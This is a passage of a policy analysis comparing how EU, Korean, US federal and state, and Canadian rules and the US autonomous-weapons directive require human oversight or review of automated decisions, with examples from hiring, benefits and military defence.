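Article 6(3) provides a narrow exemption from high-risk status for a system in one of the listed areas if it doesn't pose a significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in earlier decisions, or does preparatory work. A system that profiles people never qualifies. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026), the type of human involvement can help show that a system meets the procedural, preparatory or completed-work condition, but a provider can't exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human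 involvement".

So software that converts CVs into a standard format might escape, because the recruiter still does all the evaluating. A tool that scores the same CVs would not, even if the contract required a recruiter to confirm every score. The pattern-detection condition differs slightly because the Act mentions "proper human review" there. Software that looks for unusual marks in a teacher's past grading could qualify if it doesn't replace or influence the original grades without such a review.

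The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission presented them on 19 May 2026, more than three months late, took comments until 23 June, and has no formal timetable for adopting them. The draft guidelines cover only classification. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the high-risk requirements, where providers would expect to learn what "effectively overseen" means.

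### Where human review does remove a duty

Article 50(4) of the AI Act takes the opposite approach. An organisation that uses AI to generate or manipulate text published to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it used AI. It doesn't have to if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for the publication. A separate exception covers uses that the law authorises in criminal investigations.

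A local news site could publish AI-written reports of council meetings without a label, but only if an editor reviewed them and the publisher also took responsibility for them. The exemption doesn't cover deepfakes, so the publisher would still have to disclose that a realistic video was fabricated, even if an editor had approved it.

The justification is that a responsible editor already protects the reader. If the report wrongly accuses a councillor of corruption, the councillor knows whom to sue, whatever software wrote the sentence. This accountability argument is quite good, but it assumes that the editor does more than skim. Article 50(4) doesn't require the reviewer to have any particular competence, check facts or spend a set amount of time. A site that publishes 300 articles a day could have one employee click through them, and the rule would then create the same incentive that worries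 critics of Article 22.

Unlike Article 14, this rule already applies. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act's new transparency rules on 2 August 2026. For now, it is the main rule in the Act that gives a company's decision to involve a person immediate legal consequences.

### When the high-risk duties start

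The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

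The requirements don't cover every system already in use on their start dates. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems in the listed areas that reach the EU market before 2 December 2027 must meet them only if someone substantially modifies the systems afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not anyone modifies them.

An employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without the controls in Article 14, as long as nobody substantially modified it. The employer would also be exempt from the staffing duty in Article 26 for that tool, though Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to its decisions. Product law normally spares companies from rebuilding old products, but the exemption is hard to reconcile with the purpose of oversight. Older systems are the least likely to have a usable override, and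 the delay gives suppliers a reason to sell systems before the rules apply.

### What the draft standard would add

Article 14 leaves most engineering questions open, and the draft European standard prEN 18229-3 is the most detailed attempt to answer them. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard as providing terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for human oversight in all sectors, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. DIN has published the draft's table of contents, which shows how the drafters have approached the problem.

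The draft starts with risk management. Its headings go from identifying risk scenarios to the "reaction timeframe" and then to choosing and documenting measures. That order makes sense because a provider would first work out what could go wrong and how quickly someone would have to respond, before deciding whether to rely on an alarm, a permanent operator or something else. A daily review may be fast enough if a wrongly ranked candidate will not hear back for a week, but it is probably too slow for a system that controls pressure in a gas network.

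A separate clause deals with cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. For example, a system that balances an electricity grid may react within milliseconds, so a stop button won't help an operator who needs a second to notice the problem. Another clause is headed "overload and conflict". Overload presumably includes an operator who receives more alerts than they can assess. Conflict might mean overseers who disagree, or one overseer with competing tasks.

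The draft sorts measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In a hospital, staff might review a sample of last month's triage scores, respond when the system flags an unusual patient, or watch the scores as they appear. None of these categories includes approving each output before it takes effect. Only the clause on remote biometric identification refers to preventing "unreviewed identification outputs". This supports the reading that Article 14 generally requires the ability to intervene and makes approval compulsory only for biometric matches.

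Including retrospective review is more controversial. It can reveal patterns that nobody would see in a single case, but it comes too late to help a patient the system wrongly sent home. Whether retrospective review is acceptable by itself will depend on how strictly the standard ties each class of measure to the reaction timeframe.

The draft's clauses on deployers include conditions for leaving oversight measures to them and "limitations on residual risk". These could stop a provider from building a poor product and relying on the deployer's staff to catch its mistakes, which Article 14(3) doesn't clearly prevent. The draft also has separate functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for moving the system to a safe state, so a single "reject" button may not be enough.

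One clause on automation bias covers awareness and another covers testing. Testing would go beyond Article 14, which only covers awareness. But both clauses and the next one begin on page 21, so automation bias gets less than a page. Biometric identification gets about two pages, with its own rules on reviewers' competence and on "manual reviewer independence mechanisms", which might require the software to hide the first reviewer's answer from the second.

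The public contents don't show how to calculate a reaction timeframe, or whether the draft includes any figures. They also don't show whom a provider must test for automation bias, what result would count as a failure, or what must happen when nobody can intervene in time. In that case, a provider might have to add automatic limits or only document the problem. Nor do the headings show whether a clause contains a requirement or a recommendation. The full draft costs from €105.20, which is little for a company but may deter a job applicant who wants to know how a supplier must design the hiring software.

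### Where the standard stands after the enquiry

Human oversight became a separate document only recently. AESIA's guide, from December 2025, still refers to a single draft covering logging, transparency and human oversight. The register of Serbia's standards institute, ISS (2026), lists Part 3 as a new project approved on 11 March 2026. BSI's catalogue dates the British draft for comment to 30 July. The German enquiry ended on 7 October.

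National standards bodies vote on a draft at the end of an enquiry. No result for prEN 18229-3 seemed to be public by early December 2026, so it was still a draft. The European Parliament's timeline lists only one of the Act's harmonised standards as published, on quality management, and describes the rest as under development. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that this standard, EN 18286, gained its legal effect when the Commission had its reference published in the Official Journal, which the Commission announced on 19 October. The oversight standard's reference would also have to be published there for it to gain the same effect.

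CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for speeding up delayed AI standards. If the enquiry has a positive outcome, the two European standards bodies can publish without a formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. If they use this procedure for prEN 18229-3, an expert who pointed out in September that the test for automation bias was too weak might see no change in the first edition, and providers could rely on that edition for years.

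Parliament voted for the words "effectively overseen", but technical committees will largely decide what they mean in practice, which raises the question of who can see and influence those decisions. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Engineers are better placed than legislators to define a safe state for an insulin pump, but how much time a reviewer should give each person is a more political question. It would be odd to settle that in a standard that most citizens have to buy.

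### Spain's "forced error" test

Providers can already use AESIA's guide, although it is not binding. The agency developed it from a pilot in which companies worked with authorities on meeting the Act's requirements. The guide's most distinctive suggestion is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether the people using it notice.

The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and during training. In the insulin example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to recognise the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. In the guide's other example, the system suggests a welfare payment that doesn't match a family's income and needs, and the official has to correct it. The deployer then analyses the responses to assess how well each person can oversee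 the system.

This tests behaviour, while a training certificate shows only attendance. It also gives the deployer evidence for Article 26, since a doctor who accepts eight wrong doses out of ten plainly lacks the necessary competence or attention. Checklists are easier to administer, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that they may fall short of the Act's broader goal of reducing risk.

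AESIA limits the mode to test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could have real consequences. That is sensible for insulin, but it makes the test easier to pass. People tend to check more carefully when they know they are being tested, and a doctor who spots every planted error may be approving doses without checking them months later. Deployers could repeat the test without warning by mixing realistic cases into ordinary training sessions. They could also look at how often staff override the system in live use, though a low rate might only mean that the system is usually right.

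### South Korea's duty for high-impact AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, covers similar topics in far fewer words. It defines "high-impact" AI as systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in areas such as healthcare, energy, hiring and loan assessment. Article 34 requires companies that offer such AI, or products and services that use it, to have a risk management plan, a way to explain results as far as technically possible, measures to protect users, documentation, and "human management and supervision" of the system.

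The Korean Act doesn't say what the supervisor must be able to do. It has no equivalent of the five abilities in Article 14, and it doesn't require a stop button or confirmation of a biometric match by two people. The government can fill in details through decrees and guidance, which are easier to update than a statute. A company that assigned a competent engineer to monitor its system would probably comply, but it is less clear whether one that assigned an untrained manager with no power to intervene would.

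The penalties are also much lighter. A company that breaches Article 34 can expect an order to correct the problem, and can be fined up to 30 million won (less than €20,000) if it ignores the order. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Still, Korean companies already have a general duty of human supervision for high-impact AI, while European companies have until December 2027 to prepare for a much more specific one.

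### The four questions for Article 14

The table first shows the answers to the four questions under Article 14 alone, then adds Article 26 and the published headings of the draft standard. The Spanish and Korean texts follow for comparison.

| Text | Who oversees | With what authority | With what information | In how much time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 alone | Whoever the deployer assigns, but two competent people for biometric matches | To disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system | The system's capacities and limits, and help with interpreting its output | Not specified |
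| Articles 14 and 26 | People with the necessary competence and training | The same powers, which the deployer must let them use | The same, with the provider's instructions and the "necessary support" | Not specified, unless "support" includes time |
| Article 14 with the draft standard | "Designated persons", with training material | Separate functions for disregarding, overriding, reversing and reaching a safe state | Support for interpreting outputs, and alerts where the provider chooses them | A "reaction timeframe", with no public figure |
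| AESIA (guidance) | Trained staff who have passed an evaluation | Usually to validate each action, and always to deactivate the system | Explanations in language that suits their role | Not specified |
| South Korea, Article 34 | A human | "Management and supervision" | Not specified for the supervisor | Not specified |

The standard would make the largest difference to the last column. It is written mainly for providers, so it can't set how many people an employer puts on a shift, and following it would give a presumption of conformity only with the provider's requirements. But the draft also has a clause on instructions for use, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions they receive. If a provider had to state in those instructions that an overseer needs to respond to an alert within 30 seconds, a deployer that gave one employee 40 systems to watch could be breaking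 the law. The time limit would then be binding on the deployer, even though the standard is voluntary and the provider would have chosen the number.

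## The view that people must be able to reach a human reviewer afterwards

Some rules let an AI system decide, or help decide, as long as anyone who objects can get a person to review the decision. This avoids having an employee watch 40 systems, or read every rejected application, and spend most of the day on outputs that nobody would dispute. The GDPR and the UK's new articles include this right among their safeguards. It is the main form of human oversight in Colorado's new law, and the US and Canadian governments also rely on it for their own use of AI.

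### Why wait for a complaint

The hiring manager in the earlier example had about 20 minutes for 280 weak-looking candidates, or four seconds each. If only ten of them asked for a review, the same 20 minutes would allow two minutes each, enough to read a short application. Those ten cases would probably contain more mistakes than ten chosen at random, because people who know they meet the criteria have more reason to object.

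The person who complains can also supply facts that the system lacked. The warehouse employee in the Dutch authority's example could mention the dentist appointment, which even a conscientious reviewer might not learn from the file. And a complaint gives the reviewer a specific question to answer. That should make it harder to approve the output without checking it, although a reviewer who has already seen the system's score may still be influenced by it.

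When review comes afterwards, people who are happy with a decision don't have to wait for a clerk to confirm it. This argument works best for decisions that are numerous, usually right and easy to reverse. It is much weaker for someone like the suspended Uber driver.

### What triggers a review in Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* lets people ask for a human review if an automated system "materially influenced" a consequential decision and the outcome was adverse. Consequential decisions are those about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. An adverse outcome can be a refusal, or a price or terms so much worse than those similar customers get that they are likely to limit access. The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the law firm Holland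 & Knight (2026).

A system materially influences a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. This is true even if a person makes the final decision. If a recruiter in Denver carefully weighs a tool's score and then rejects a candidate, the candidate can still ask for a review, a right the UK's Article 22C would not give them. Colorado employers therefore gain little from adding a token reviewer. They can avoid the duty by using software that only summarises or organises applications, as long as it doesn't produce a score or recommendation that affects the result.

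### What the reviewer must be able to do

Colorado defines "meaningful human review" more fully than most laws. The company chooses the reviewer, who must be trained in how to conduct the review and have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and must not "default to the system output". The reviewer also needs enough information to understand what the output is for, its main limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it. The company doesn't have to disclose source code or other trade secrets.

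The requirement to consider primary evidence may be the most useful part. A landlord's reviewer would have to read the applicant's payslips and references, if available, instead of rereading the score that a screening company calculated from them. The ban on defaulting to the output is harder to enforce, since a reviewer who agrees with the system after ten seconds leaves the same record as one who agrees after careful thought. The definition also doesn't require the reviewer to be someone new, so the manager who rejected a candidate could apparently review their own decision.

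### The limits on Colorado's duty

Companies must offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the act doesn't define. A small lender would struggle to argue that reconsidering a few refusals is too expensive, but a company that rejects 50,000 job applicants a year might argue that it can't review thousands of them, which would weaken the right where automation is heaviest. The attorney general must adopt rules on the right to review by 1 January 2027, and these could settle the question.

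The act sets no deadline for the review itself. After an adverse decision, the company has 30 days to send a notice that describes the system's role and explains how to request a review, by which time the flat has probably gone to someone else.

Several exemptions also narrow the right. It mostly doesn't cover health-care organisations subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, except in their employment decisions. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate rules on algorithms generally count as compliant. Many fraud-prevention tools also fall outside the act, so someone flagged for fraud because of a misplaced comma might have no right to human review.

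Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so individuals can't sue under it. If a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must usually give the company 60 days to fix it before taking action, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Although the act covers every large employer and bank in the state, the legislature provided only $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming that the state's law department would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

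### How it differs from the 2024 act

SB 26-189 replaced Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which never took effect. Governor Polis signed the new law weeks before the old one's start date of 30 June 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2026), after two years of delays, failed amendments and a federal lawsuit (National Law Review, *Colorado's SB 26-189*, 2026).

The 2024 act would have required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination (Brightmine, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The new act dropped requirements including duties of care, risk assessments and notices to the attorney general, and replaced them with notices to the people affected, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

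This moves much of the work of finding faults from the company to the individual. If a hiring tool ranked older applicants lower, the employer would have been expected to look for the pattern under the 2024 act. Under the new act, the problem might surface only if rejected applicants ask for reviews. Discrimination law still applies, and the new act voids contract terms that shift liability for a company's own discriminatory use of these systems onto its supplier or customer. The new act may also protect people better than the more ambitious 2024 act if it takes effect, since the earlier act kept getting postponed.

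### The US federal government's own AI

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues a different set of rules for federal agencies. Its director set out the current ones in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration. M-25-21 imposes minimum practices on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on such things as people's rights, safety or access to government services. As in the EU, AI can fall into this category even if a person oversees the decision.

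Agencies must give operators periodic training on the system they use and assess whether they can interpret its output and act on it. They must also ensure human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", but Vought doesn't specify what the overseer must be able to do. "When practicable", the system needs a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. The fail-safe need not involve human approval. When a safety mechanism has to act at once, the agency must find another suitable form of oversight and accountability.

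The memorandum says that, where appropriate, people must be able to get "a timely human review" of a decision that AI helped to make, and to appeal if the decision harms them. An agency can use an appeals process it already has. But the memorandum doesn't define "timely" or require that the reviewer see any particular evidence. It also creates no rights for the public, so a person whose loan application an agency refuses can't rely on it in court to demand a review.

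An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system if following them would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Small, temporary pilot programmes are exempt if the officer certifies them. The intelligence agencies don't have to follow the practices.

### How agencies report compliance

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that their high-impact systems followed the minimum practices, and must stop using any that don't. They must publish a compliance plan every two years until 2036. Most must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, although the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Agencies report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary of the reasons. An outsider can therefore find out that an agency uses a benefits algorithm and has waived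 the appeals requirement. The memorandum doesn't require agencies to publish how many people appealed or how often they won, which would be better evidence of whether the reviews work.

The memorandum seems to have gone unamended until at least early 2026. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) describes only two memoranda, one from each administration, and traces both to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academia.

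### Canada's four levels

Canada gives people a larger role in automated decisions as the stakes rise. Its directive covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, even if an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, departments first complete a questionnaire that places the system in one of four levels. Level I decisions have little impact and are often easy to reverse, while Level IV decisions have very high impacts that are often irreversible. Systems at Levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, the process must include specific points for human intervention, and a human must make the final decision. At every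 level, departments must offer any applicable way to challenge the decision.

A minor decision might therefore involve a person only if someone objects, while a serious one also needs a person involved before it is made. This is a sensible answer to the problem of the suspended driver, because it relies on later review mainly where that review can still undo the harm. Training requirements also increase with the level. Staff need no training at Level I, but at Level IV they need recurring courses, and the department must be able to verify that they completed them.

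The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards. A system that scores 90 risk points has 53% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III, where a human must make the final decision. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, it can deduct 15% from the risk score. That lowers the system to 45% and Level II, where a human doesn't have to make the final decision. The deduction is reasonable if the safeguards reduce the risk, but the department answers the questions about its own project.

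The government amended the directive in June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) had proposed making ways to challenge a decision "timely, effective, and easy to access". It had also proposed that the human at Levels III and IV review the system's recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness, which would make it harder to treat a signature as a final decision. According to the assessment tool's guidance, dated May 2026, human involvement still increases with the level, and people can challenge decisions at all four levels.

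### California's "No Robo Bosses Act"

California's SB 947 covers decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier version in October 2025, calling its rules overly broad (Bloomberg Government, *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline*, 2025). He signed the narrower SB 947 on 30 September 2026 (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026), and it applies from 1 July 2027 (Employment Practices Solutions, *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)*, 2026).

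Employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely on one "primarily", a human reviewer must corroborate the decision with other information, such as managers' evaluations, peer reviews and personnel files. The employer must also give the worker written notice that it primarily used AI, describe the data involved and name a person who can explain the decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting. Workers can also ask to see the data, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), an article republished by the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author.

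The worker doesn't have to complain to get this review, so SB 947 is closer to the view that a person must take part in each decision. The worker's options afterwards are more limited, because the contact person's duty to explain the dismissal doesn't include the power to reverse it.

Requiring outside information is a good idea, since a reviewer who sees only the system's own data can do little more than repeat its reasoning. "Corroborate" is a worse choice of word, because it could encourage the reviewer to search a personnel file for anything that supports the dismissal, and most files contain something that does. An employer might also claim that it didn't "primarily" rely on the system because the system was only one of several factors. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, so they may have to decide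 what counts as primary reliance.

### The four questions for review afterwards

| Text | Who oversees | With what authority | With what information | In how much time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | A trained person whom the company chooses | To approve, modify or override the decision | Available primary evidence, and the output's purpose, limits, inputs and main factors | No deadline for the review |
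| OMB M-25-21 | Trained operators, and a human reviewer on appeal | Not specified | Training on the particular system for operators, but nothing specified for reviewers | "Timely" |
| Canada, Levels I and II (2023 text) | Whoever handles the challenge | Depends on the type of challenge | Not specified | Not specified |
| Canada, Levels III and IV (2023 text) | An official with training on the system | To make the final decision | Documentation on the system's design and functions | Not specified |
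| California SB 947 | A human reviewer | To corroborate the decision | Information from outside the system | No known minimum |

### People who never complain

All of these arrangements except California's review and Canada's two higher levels depend on someone objecting. People can object only if they know that a decision harmed them and that an automated system influenced it, and often they know neither. Vought acknowledges that an AI application may "silently" decline to take an action, and that the people affected may not know how far AI influenced a decision. For example, if a system doesn't select someone's unsafe housing for an extra inspection, that person receives no refusal letter to appeal. Yet none of the seven minimum practices in M-25-21 requires an agency to tell individuals that it used AI in their case. Canada's 2023 text requires no advance notice at Level I, though the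 2024 proposals would have required it.

Colorado handles this better. Companies must describe the system's role in the notice, and people can then ask for the system's name, version and developer, if the company has received those details. That helps a tenant whose landlord relied on a score from one company that used data from another. But people can't tell from a notice that a decision was wrong. A rejected candidate doesn't see the weaker applications that succeeded. Someone who is overcharged for insurance can't compare their quote with those of similar customers, so they depend on the insurer to recognise the outcome as adverse and notify them.

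Even people who suspect a mistake may not have the time, confidence or language skills to challenge it. Colorado requires notices that people with disabilities or limited English can reasonably use, and OMB tells agencies to avoid unnecessary burdens on people who appeal. Both measures should help, but someone who urgently needs a flat may sensibly keep looking for one instead of contesting a refusal.

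### What appeals can reveal

The best reply is that one person's complaint can help people who never complained. Suppose a benefits office refuses 10,000 applications and later reverses 50 of them on appeal. If 40 of those 50 applicants had protected addresses, which left the address field empty, the office can trace the problem to that field, fix the system and reopen similar cases. A clerk reviewing applications one at a time might never notice the pattern.

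This works only if someone collects the results and looks for patterns. Canada's 2024 proposals would have required departments to document complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and to use them to identify and correct problems. Colorado requires companies to keep records for three years to show that they complied, but it doesn't require them to analyse their reviews. From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year on enforcement actions and the time given to companies to fix violations. The report doesn't have to include how many people asked for a review or how many decisions changed.

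Appeals are also a skewed sample. They rarely reveal people whom a system wrongly approved, and they miss faults that the victims can't see, such as a ranking that puts every woman a few places too low. Few appeals might mean that the system is accurate or that the form is too hard to find. To find out which, an organisation would also have to check a random sample of the decisions that nobody contested, which would take far less time than reviewing all of them.

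## The view that human judgement belongs before the system is used

An appeal can't reverse a missile strike, and people often can't intervene during one either. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 15 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second. The crew have 50 seconds to respond. If ten missiles arrive together, they have five seconds for each. The ship could be lost if its defence system had to wait for an officer to approve every shot.

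On this view, the human decision that matters comes before the system is used, when someone decides whether to use it, where, against what and for how long. A captain can make that decision with a map, a legal adviser and an hour to think. The draft European standard addresses the same problem in civilian products, in its clause on cases where people cannot feasibly intervene in real time.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once the military puts a system into service. If an operator's screen shows only a dot and a score, a general can't add the missing information during a battle. The group wants suppliers to show that their systems meet standards such as robustness and explainability before they win a contract.

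### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main example is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It covers the military's autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not cyber weapons or mines. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that it doesn't bind the CIA.

The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government explained that the word is deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. It added that human judgement can consist of decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require manual control of it. Human Rights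 Watch (2023) criticised the department for leaving the phrase as ambiguous as it was in 2012. The think tank CNAS (2023) notes that the phrase is a centrepiece of the US position at the UN, so changing it would have been very significant.

The directive is more specific about limits. A weapon must complete its attack within a timeframe and an area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get further input from the operator. But the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander could intend an attack to last ten minutes or two days.

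### Why nobody has to approve each attack

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon that needed a person to approve each attack would not fit this definition. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, stresses that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 version also does neither.

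A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. If an operator picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks and fires homing missiles at it, the missiles are semi-autonomous. If the operator instead sends a drone to hunt for any tank of a certain model, the drone is autonomous, because a type of target doesn't count as a specific group.

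Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review that the directive requires for most autonomous ones. This creates an incentive to add a token operator, like the incentive to add a token reviewer in hiring. A weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if software finds the targets, suggests them and ranks the ones the operator selects, as long as the operator keeps control over the selection. The definition doesn't specify how long the operator must look at each suggestion. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

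The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it might not cover software that only recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating a whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

### Two reviews by senior officials

Most autonomous weapons need approval twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development. The same officials must approve it again before the military puts it into service, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering.

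At the first review, the officials check that the design allows for human judgement, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a preliminary legal review and a plan for testing. At the second review, they check that the controls, training and tactics have been shown to work. A substantial change to the algorithms, mission, environment or targets requires a new review.

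The ship's defences in the opening example wouldn't need this review. The directive exempts weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target only objects such as missiles. It doesn't exempt autonomous weapons that target people with lethal force, but it doesn't prohibit them.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, Congress now requires the department to report any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration. The department has disclosed little about which weapons it has reviewed, as DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes, so outsiders still know little about how the process works in practice.

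### Testing and training

A judgement made in advance depends on knowing how the weapon will behave, so the directive requires much more testing than most laws on civilian AI. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour nobody anticipated. They must test again after changes to the system. Before a weapon enters service, they must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

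The military services must certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgement, and must periodically review whether operators and commanders understand the system's limits. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status and include clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The operator of an "operator-supervised" weapon must also be able to stop an attack before it causes "unacceptable levels of damage".

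These duties are thorough as written, but a congressional watchdog reported in October 2026 that, according to officials, the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects don't always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (NPR, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). This matters more under this view than under the others, because if a test is skipped, there may be nobody who can catch the error later.

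### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. It isn't clear whether the department met that deadline, so the duties described here are those in the 2023 text.

In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised concerns about rapidly updating the rules in a way that shortens testing or limits human judgement. A hastily approved weapon could fire on American or allied troops. But the rules could also become obsolete, and an annual review is a sensible way to avoid that if it doesn't weaken the tests each time.

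The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had taken coercive action against the AI company Anthropic for refusing to remove contractual safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Those safeguards also set limits before use, but the supplier had chosen them, and the administration wants the chain of command to make that decision.

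Some in Congress want to put the limits in a statute. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told the armed services committees that the department can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote. According to Gizmodo, Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the HALO Act, would go much further than the directive by giving a human commander the final say over any course of action an autonomous weapon takes.

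### Meaningful human control

Critics of the US approach usually call for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Philosophers have since defined it more exactly, with two conditions. The system's behaviour must change when the relevant people's reasons change, and at least one person involved in its design or use must understand it and be in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

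Campaigners and many governments want something that an inspector could check. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target people, or whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. For the rest, it wants binding limits on:

- the types of target, for example only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks;
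- the duration, area and scale of use;
- the situations of use, for example only places without civilians;
- the way people and the weapon interact, so that a person can supervise it, intervene in time and switch it off.

The directive addresses some of the same issues, but the commander chooses the time and area, and only some weapons need an operator who can intervene. Supporters of the Red Cross position want states to agree on the limits beforehand, so that a commander under pressure couldn't loosen them.

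The US reasonably replies that a rule focused on control could favour an unguided artillery shell over a weapon that identifies its own target. No one can control the shell once it leaves the barrel, while the self-targeting weapon might hit fewer civilians. This is mainly an argument against requiring intervention in every case. It doesn't justify letting a weapon that searches for targets by itself operate with no limit on duration or area.

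### Geneva and Shenzhen

After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments didn't decide whether it will be legally binding. The US had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

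Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month, but the two sides gave different accounts of the outcome. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

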